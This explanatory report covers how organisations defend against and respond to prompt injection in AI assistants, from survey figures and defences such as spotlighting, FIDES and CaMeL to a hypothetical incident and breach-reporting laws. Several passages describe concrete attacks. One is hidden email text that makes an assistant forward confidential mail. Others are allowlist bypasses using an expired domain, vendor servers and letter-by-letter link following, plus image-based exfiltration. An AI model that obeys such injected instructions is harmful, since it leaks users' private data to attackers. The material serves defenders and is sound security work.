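The technology news site VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". Of these, 34.7% said yes, and the other 65.3% either said no or could not confirm it. Later in the article reporting these results, VentureBeat describes the whole 65.3% as organisations "without dedicated defenses", and the figure is frequently quoted as the share of organisations with no dedicated defence against prompt injection.

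The share without such tools could therefore be well below 65.3%. The question was also about purchases, so a company that relied on its model provider's built-in protection or had written its own filter could correctly answer no. The sample is also small. Exactly 100 answers could not produce a share of 34.7%, but 34 out of 98 would. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, which puts the share with dedicated tools between roughly 25% and 44%.

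Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found a similar figure for a broader category, with 34% of organisations using prompt filtering or other controls on input and output. Darktrace sells AI-based security software. More organisations used model monitoring (42%) and data loss prevention tools (54%), and only 4% had no controls for generative AI. Many organisations without a prompt filter therefore have some other protection, though it may not detect an injection.

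BCG's figure is lower. It found that fewer than 20% of about 300 cybersecurity leaders had adopted prompt injection detection and 23% monitored or logged their agents. A BCG slide deck describes what appears to be the same survey of 302 people, which BCG conducted with the research firm GLG in March 2026. BCG asked about detection specifically, while VentureBeat and Darktrace also counted other kinds of filter, which may explain much of the difference.

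BCG also found that organisations with more of these controls were far less likely to report serious harm from attacks on their AI or from leaks through it. This is compatible with Proofpoint's finding that organisations with controls reported more incidents, since noticing an incident early can keep it small. But organisations that buy such controls probably also have larger security teams and better other defences, so BCG's result doesn't show that the controls prevented the harm.

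Comprehensive programmes are rarer still. SandboxAQ, an AI and security company, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in 2025 and found that 79% of organisations were running AI in production but only 6% had a full security strategy designed for it (BetaNews, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025). Only 28% had carried out a full security assessment of their AI, and most still relied on older rule-based tools. In Georgian's 2026 survey of software companies, 55% of respondents said their use of AI had outpaced their ability to secure it, and the companies furthest along with AI were the most aware of this gap.

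## What limits the harm when an attack gets through?

Once an assistant follows an injected instruction, the damage depends on what it can reach and what it can do without approval. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises organisations to design systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. Organisations can reduce the assistant's access, ask a person to confirm risky actions, or close the routes by which data leaves. In the strictest designs, software tracks the origin of every piece of text and blocks actions that break a rule. Some of these designs stopped every attack in published tests, but their agents also completed far fewer tasks.

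### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison (2025) names this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and argues that the only safe course is to avoid combining all three.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an example. An employee asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains invisible white text that tells the assistant to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Removing any one of the three parts blocks the theft, but each removal has a cost:

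| What the company removes | Why the theft fails | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the assistant sees only the message that is open | It has no other messages to forward | Searches of the mailbox, and replies that draw on earlier mail |
| Untrusted content: the assistant reads only mail written by colleagues | It never receives the attacker's text | Help with mail from customers and suppliers |
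| A way out: the assistant can write drafts but cannot send anything or load outside links and images | The confidential messages stay in the mailbox | Automatic replies and live web searches |

The removal has to be complete. A colleague may forward the vendor's email, for example, and bring the hidden text back in.

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is the easiest part to remove without making an assistant far less useful. Vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by closing that route. They can't do this when a customer combines tools from several companies, because no single vendor controls the combination. A single tool can also supply every part an attack needs. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code, that could read public reports written by anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes.

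### Least privilege

Giving an employee access to too many files in Microsoft 365 increases the number that Copilot can leak. Customers can limit Copilot's access by attaching sensitivity labels to files. Microsoft says its data governance product, Purview, can then control which files Copilot uses and stop it from summarising labelled ones. Many organisations have not done this basic work. IBM found that only 40% of the breached organisations in its study used access controls on AI models and data.

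Microsoft recommends giving an agent each privilege only when it needs it and removing it after use, so that a hijacked agent has few permissions to misuse. For coding agents, Willison suggests login details that work only on test accounts with strict spending limits, which would be of little use to a thief.

Least privilege cannot remove access that the task itself requires. An assistant that searches a mailbox has to be able to read the mailbox.

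### Human confirmation

Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the employee has to send it. Gemini can ask for confirmation before it deletes calendar events. These checks fail when people approve things without reading them, which happens often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

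Habit explains the fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% better than carelessness does. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own systems, but that would lower the rate throughout a session.

Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because auto mode lets customers run its models for longer without interruption. The check is also a classifier, so it reduces the risk but doesn't set a firm limit.

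People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some of those plans just because they were unhelpful, but the gap suggests that a company should ask for confirmation only for the few actions that matter, such as a payment or an email to a new address.

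Whoever decides which actions need approval can also mistake a risky action for a harmless one. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison describes how such an email could contain an external image. Loading the image when the user opened the email could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

### Closing the way out

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. The setting replaces live web pages with stored copies and turns off agent mode, file downloads and Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak attacked. Willison welcomes the setting because it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI model that an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against someone determined to steal data.

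The setting does not affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't automatically disable connected apps in company-managed workspaces, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against letting the assistant write to an app if an outsider might be able to see the result.

Many products use a list of approved sites instead of blocking all outside traffic. EchoLeak got past such a list through a Microsoft service, and researchers have since found similar gaps elsewhere, which Willison has collected:

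- Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads.
- The list for Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor made the agent upload the user's files there, into an account that an attacker could open.
- Claude's chat product could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them.

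In all three cases the software enforced its rule, but the rule allowed too much. Anthropic closed the letter-by-letter route by no longer letting Claude follow links found on fetched pages, and Salesforce corrected its list. A company that keeps its own list should check whether an outsider could receive data through any entry on it. Email needs the same scrutiny. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an otherwise isolated agent is allowed to send email, an injection can put stolen data in a plausible-looking message.

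### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, marks outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it, but does not restrict what the assistant can do. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

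- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code, such as base64, that a capable model can read.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, more than half the attacks worked. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the same model answered questions about the documents, the success rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

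Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them but had little effect on GPT-4 in most cases.

The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the models date from 2023. An attacker who learns the delimiters can copy them, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting and suggest random marks that change with every request.

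Google tested a similar method on emails, inserting a mark every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an attack. If so, the marks are less useful for showing the model where text came from than their designers hoped, and they may offer little protection against an injection that doesn't use a familiar phrase.

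*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its injections after learning which ones had worked. Most either failed or made the agent considerably less useful, but some that restricted the agent's actions held. Attacks succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to the outside text, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email requested. Employees can therefore reduce the risk by naming the action they want.

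### FIDES

FIDES, also from Microsoft, tracks where information came from and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label:

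```
who may read the result      = readers of x ∩ readers of y
who may have influenced it   = writers of x ∪ writers of y
```

If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model, which chooses the agent's actions, calls the tool that reads mail.
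2. The software labels the emails as untrusted, stores them, and gives the planning model only a reference to them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The software stores this as untrusted too.
4. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to the colleague.
5. Before anything goes out, the software checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient did not depend on untrusted text. It can also check that the recipient may read everything in the summary.

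An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads it.

The planning model sometimes needs to know what the emails contain, for example to add a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one. FIDES can handle this by letting the second model return only "yes" or "no". An attacker could still force the wrong answer but could hardly fit a new instruction into it.

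Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. The basic agent in this table reads all tool results directly:

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rule checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Basic, with rule checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
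| FIDES, no rule checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES, with rule checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner. Both agents had rule checks on in that comparison. FIDES's task completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

Part of this loss comes from the model. GPT-4o sometimes confused the references to stored data. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably do better. But a better model can't recover tasks that the rules forbid. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to pay a bill, and FIDES blocks the payment because an outsider could have written the file. The yes-or-no feature might recover some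 of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues left it out of the test.

The count of zero successful attacks also depends on accurate labels and on what counts as an attack. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no such list for its own data. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on, which the researchers reviewed by hand and concluded were not real injections. One reason for excluding a case was that the attack changed only text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking confidential data.

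### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the models more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from outside text, such as a date in an email, a second model that can't call tools extracts it. The software tags each extracted value and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

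Separating the models stops an injection from adding a tool call, but it doesn't protect the content of the calls already planned. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the second model copies private notes into a reply that the program then sends. The tags are meant to catch leaks like this.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that planted false data instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% of the time against one using the CaMeL defence with normal tracking. None succeeded against CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence. According to the paper, complete rules are much harder to write for real workplaces.

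Indirect influence is difficult to track. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above some amount, the email's arrival reveals something about the balance even if the text does not. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that CaMeL blocks this simple case but misses a variant in which the program uses the balance to decide whether to change another value. CaMeL updates that value's tag only if the change happens, so an unchanged value is still tagged as public even though it reveals as much about the balance as a changed one.

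Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its rule checks on as with them off. Their own system, with checks always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without them and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that better designs can reduce how many tasks are lost to security checks, though the result covers only banking tasks.

CaMeL also requires developers to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because its planning model has to write the program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents this as a modest, one-time job.

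Running costs rise too. On a typical AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 tasks that involved controlling a computer cost $5.40 in total with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. FIDES calls its planning model again after each step, which probably explains much of the difference.

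### Attacks that only distort an answer

An attacker doesn't need a way to send data out to make an assistant alter figures, as in Måløy's Word attack, or write a false summary. OpenAI warns that Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent wrong answers caused by a malicious file. FIDES has the same limit. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make the second model return an empty summary.

A stricter proposed rule also requires the content of a message to be trusted. This would prevent the agent from sending anyone a summary of outside mail, which is one of the main things people want it for. A company can instead have someone check important figures against the original documents before acting on them, and keep earlier versions of files so it can undo changes. People may skip these checks out of habit, so the company should reserve them for decisions where an error would be expensive.

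### Google's layered defence

Gemini in Google Workspace combines several of these measures. It uses classifiers, blocks outside images and unsafe links, and asks for confirmation. Google also surrounds the text Gemini reads with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore other instructions. According to Gavish, a central system holds the fixed rules, including which tools Gemini may use one after another.

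Several layers of defence protect better than one only if they fail on different attacks. Google uses its catalogue of known attacks to train both the classifiers and Gemini, so an unfamiliar attack might get past both. The block on outside images would still work, because it does not depend on recognising the attack. Google tests Workspace with and without each new defence, but its posts give no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

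### What a customer can set

A company that buys a finished assistant controls only some of these measures:

| Measure | What the customer can set | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | File permissions, sensitivity labels and connected apps | How the assistant combines material from different sources |
| Confirmation | The default approval mode in Claude Code | Which actions Copilot or Gemini asks about |
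| Limits on outgoing data | Lockdown Mode and app actions in ChatGPT | Which images and links Copilot or Gemini displays |
| Spotlighting | Only in agents the customer builds | Whether and how the assistant marks outside text |
| Tracking where information came from | Only in agents the customer builds | Whether the assistant does this at all |

A company that builds its own agent has to make the decisions a vendor would otherwise make. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in its Agent Framework, as an experimental feature. Developers have to label each source of data themselves, and the software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads incoming mail, the agent will treat a stranger's email as trusted.

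## What do organisations do after an attack, and whom must they tell?

After a successful prompt injection, an organisation has to stop the assistant from doing more harm, keep the evidence, find every copy of the hostile text and work out what data leaked. Ordinary incident plans cover much of this, but the same injection may not work twice, and the vendor may change the assistant during the investigation. Under the main reporting laws, the duty to report depends on the harm rather than the technique, so an organisation may not have to tell anyone about a successful injection.

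### The available guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to incident response that other bodies use as a starting point. In May 2026, NIST was still planning to update the guide for attacks on AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classes prompt injection as a cybersecurity incident and puts harm from model malfunctions, such as hallucinations, in a separate category. The distinction is hard to apply on the first day, when responders may know only that the assistant gave a false answer or took a strange action.

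Two guides give more detailed advice. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, offers a shorter guide for organisations whose assistants connect to email and files. The two largely agree, and an invented incident shows how their advice would work in practice.

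### One incident from discovery to retest

Suppose a furniture wholesaler in the EU uses an assistant hosted by an outside vendor. The assistant can read supplier emails, search customer files, save notes between sessions and send email. On Tuesday morning a purchasing clerk finds a message in the sent folder that no employee wrote. The message had a customer list attached and went to an unfamiliar address.

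The wholesaler first has to decide how serious the attack is. *AI Incident Response*, a guide from the security vendor Zenity, treats a blocked injection as a detection success, an unauthorised tool action as an incident and confirmed data theft as a breach. The clerk's discovery is at least an incident, and the attachment makes a breach likely.

The next step is to stop the assistant from sending anything else. The wholesaler could switch it off completely, but it chooses to remove only the assistant's tools. It turns off email sending and disconnects the mailbox and customer files, and employees can still use the assistant for general questions. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that organisations unable to isolate the faulty part tend to shut down far more than they need to. Someone also needs the authority to act immediately.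 In the Coalition's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and the legal team advises.

The wholesaler then revokes the assistant's credentials, in case an attacker has copied an access token (a digital key that lets software into an account). Removing a tool from the settings stops the assistant from using it, but would not stop an attacker who had the token. Changing the clerk's password might not disable the token either. Microsoft lists revoking an agent's own credentials among the steps that standard security procedures leave out.

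The Coalition's guide recommends copying evidence before containment, while the Isle of Man centre's guide puts stopping ongoing harm first. The wholesaler can stop the harm first and still keep most of the evidence, because removing tools and revoking tokens leaves it intact. Deleting emails or clearing the assistant's memory would destroy evidence, so the responders make copies before doing either. They save the conversations, retrieved emails, tool calls and stored notes, along with the versions of the model and system prompt, and ask the vendor to keep its own logs.

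The tool log shows that the assistant read four supplier emails just before it sent the list, and one of them contains hidden instructions. The responders search for other copies and find the email in nine employees' mailboxes. The logs show that the assistant retrieved it for three of those employees. The responders also check what the assistant wrote afterwards and find a supplier summary in a shared folder that repeats the instructions, much as Måløy's infected Word documents did. They quarantine the emails and the summary.

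The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also target AI-based investigation tools. A model that summarises the logs will also read the attacker's instructions in them, so it should run in an isolated environment without access to email or company systems.

For one of the three employees, the assistant had saved a note based on the hostile email. Deleting the email would not remove that note, which could still influence later conversations. The Coalition's procedure for memory attacks is to suspend access to the affected memory, save a copy, examine it, and then delete or relabel the harmful entries. The responders delete everything the assistant saved for the three employees after the email arrived. They lose some useful notes but don't have to judge each one.

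The responders next establish what left the company. The sent folder shows two messages, one with the names and phone numbers of 1,150 customers and one with supplier prices. More may have leaked, because the assistant could also have sent data out in a web address, as in ShadowLeak. The vendor's records rule this out for two of the employees but are incomplete for the third. For that employee, the most that could have leaked is the contents of the files the assistant opened.

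Finally, the responders retest the assistant in an isolated copy, replacing the attacker's address with one of their own. They try the original email and several variations, because Microsoft's first fix for the Word flaw blocked only Måløy's original wording. They then restore the assistant's access in stages, first letting it read mail and later letting it send mail with an employee's approval. The Coalition recommends closer monitoring during this period and a review within one or two weeks of the incident's end.

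### When the attack doesn't happen again

In ordinary incidents, investigators can often reproduce a fault, patch it and confirm that it has gone. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that AI systems break the assumptions behind this approach, because their behaviour varies, their weaknesses may have no patch, and the evidence may not be in the usual system logs.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a failed attempt to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that the attack never worked. If an injection works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. Responders would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. This is why the Coalition for Secure AI considers it essential to save the model's original output. If the wholesaler had kept only the prompt, it might never have recreated the answer that caused the leak.

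Vendors can also fix a flaw on their own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If the wholesaler's vendor did so on Wednesday, the assistant would pass a retest on Thursday even if the wholesaler's own changes were useless. A later model update could make the assistant vulnerable again. The wholesaler should therefore record the date and model version of each test, ask the vendor what has changed, and repeat the test after updates.

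Several companies may share responsibility for one assistant, which makes the cause of an attack harder to find. The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment overnight. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command, and the customer has too few records to determine the cause. A contract can help by requiring the vendor to keep specified logs, hand them over within a fixed time and tell customers about relevant fixes.

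### How many organisations are ready?

Many organisations could not take the first step, which is to stop the AI system. In BCG's survey of 1,000 senior leaders, 16% had funded programmes to counter AI-powered attacks, up from 6% in the previous survey. EconoTimes reported that 57% of that group could stop a running AI system, compared with 27% of organisations in BCG's middle tier. If the remaining organisations did no better than the middle tier, fewer than a third of all respondents could stop one.

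The organisations with funded programmes were also ahead on other controls:

| Control | Organisations with funded programmes | Mid-tier organisations |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of their AI systems | 94% | 75% |
| Checks on AI providers' security | 93% | 69% |
| Tests of most AI security controls | 67% | 31% |
| A way to stop a running AI system | 57% | 27% |

Even in the better-prepared group, far more organisations knew which AI systems they had than could stop one.

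Of the organisations with funded programmes, 89% said they detected intrusions before any harm occurred, compared with 71% of the others. With about 160 organisations in the smaller group, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But BCG presents it only as an association, and better security in general could explain it, as it could BCG's earlier result on controls. The question also covered all kinds of intrusion, not just prompt injection.

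A programme against AI-powered attacks may do little to protect the company's own assistant, because its main purpose is to stop criminals who use AI. EconoTimes reports that 42% of respondents gave top priority to using AI in their defences, and 29% to protecting the AI they use or build.

Organisations also take a long time to add new controls. Of all respondents, 42% needed at least three months to agree that a new control was necessary, and 71% needed at least three months to deploy one. An organisation that takes that long at both stages needs at least six months, about as long as Microsoft took to fix some of the Copilot flaws. A company that cannot stop its assistant when an attack begins is therefore unlikely to gain that ability in time.

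PwC's survey of 3,934 leaders in 71 countries, conducted between May and July 2026, found a similar lack of preparation. Markovic reports that half of the security and technology executives surveyed put attacks on AI systems among their top five preparedness gaps. Only 39% of the leaders asked had fully formalised plans for keeping critical work going during a cyber incident, and nearly a quarter were not developing any. These plans cover cyber incidents in general, but they matter here because a company with no other way to answer its customers will hesitate to switch off its customer-service agent.

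PwC also found that only about half of companies had implemented data classification, the process of identifying which data is sensitive. Without it, responders may know which files an assistant opened and still need days to find out what was in them. Fewer than a quarter of leaders would let AI agents contain attacks and repair the damage without human approval, so most companies need someone available at night and at weekends to approve a shutdown.

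The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a more pessimistic figure from Sygnia, which sells incident response services. In Sygnia's survey of 600 senior IT and security leaders, 73% said their organisation would not be fully ready if a significant cyberattack happened the next day. But "fully ready" is a demanding standard, and the question wasn't about attacks on AI.

Unapproved tools are even harder to deal with, and 88% of BCG's respondents had found employees using them. A Microsoft playbook (2026) gives the example of an indirect injection that arrives through such a tool. The company may have no administrator account for the tool, no logs and no contract with the vendor. It can block the tool on its network and revoke any access to company accounts that the employee gave the tool, but it may have to rely on the employee's chat history to find out what happened.

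Organisations can practise their response at little cost by discussing an imaginary incident. The Coalition recommends doing this every quarter with staff from across the organisation. They would quickly find out, for example, whether anyone knows how to disconnect the assistant's mailbox.

### Which laws require a report?

Several reporting laws can apply to the same attack. These are the main ones in the EU and for public companies in the US:

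| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice |
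| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | A major incident in their information systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US public companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
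| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days at most, and less for deaths and some other cases |

For the wholesaler, the GDPR matters most. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The leak of the customer list meets that definition, and a stranger could use the names and phone numbers for fraud. The 72 hours begin once the wholesaler is reasonably certain that personal data has leaked. If it confirms this on Tuesday morning, it has until Friday morning to notify the data protection authority. It will probably still be searching for other copies of the email by then, but the GDPR allows it to send further details later. It must also tell the customers if the breach is likely to put them at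 high risk, for example because the list included bank details.

If the vendor discovers the leak first, the GDPR requires it to tell the wholesaler without undue delay. This duty applies to an actual breach of the wholesaler's data, not to a flaw that the vendor repairs before anyone uses it to steal data.

The other laws in the table don't apply to the wholesaler because it is not in a sector that NIS2 covers, is not a financial firm, and has no shares listed in the US. A hospital or a bank could face much shorter deadlines for the same attack, but only if the disruption or damage was serious enough. A US public company would have to judge whether the leak mattered to investors. The SEC's rule covers information systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so an incident involving a vendor-hosted assistant can be reportable.

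The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an assistant that reads supplier emails normally is not. A hidden instruction in a résumé could therefore lead to a reportable incident, but only if the result was serious, such as a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. One applicant getting an interview by tricking the software would probably not qualify. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

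The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws and that a federal one covers health data. State laws often cover specific kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, so a list of names and phone numbers may not trigger them. The Coalition advises organisations to get legal help, since one incident can involve several jurisdictions with different deadlines.

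### Attacks that leave no public record

None of the laws in the table would have required the wholesaler to report the incident if a filter had blocked the email, if the assistant had sent out only the supplier prices, which contain no personal data, or if it had only changed a delivery figure in an internal report. The attacker would have succeeded in the last two cases, and either could have been expensive. A contract might still have obliged the wholesaler to tell the supplier about the prices.

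The reports organisations make under the GDPR and NIS2 often stay out of public view, because they go to authorities that don't routinely publish each one. The GDPR also requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report. Some organisations may therefore hold written records of prompt injections that only a regulator can demand to see.

SEC filings are public, but they cover only material incidents. They focus on the nature, scope, timing and impact of an incident, and a company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. A filing could describe unauthorised access to customer records without mentioning that the attacker got in through an assistant, and anyone searching the filings for prompt injection would miss the incident.

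Voluntary databases fill only part of this gap. The AI Incident Database relies on community reports, so someone outside the company has to learn about the incident or someone inside has to share it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, also accepts submissions. According to the Coalition, organisations often don't submit reports because they would first have to remove personal data from them. Many probably also want to avoid bad publicity.

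The lack of public cases affects the official guidance too. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a NIST presentation on revising its response guide, includes a discussion question about which example incidents justify new guidance. The wholesaler could contribute an example without naming its customers, by describing how the email arrived, which tools the assistant used and which guardrails failed. It could also send the hostile email privately to the vendor, so that the vendor can protect its other customers from the same attack.
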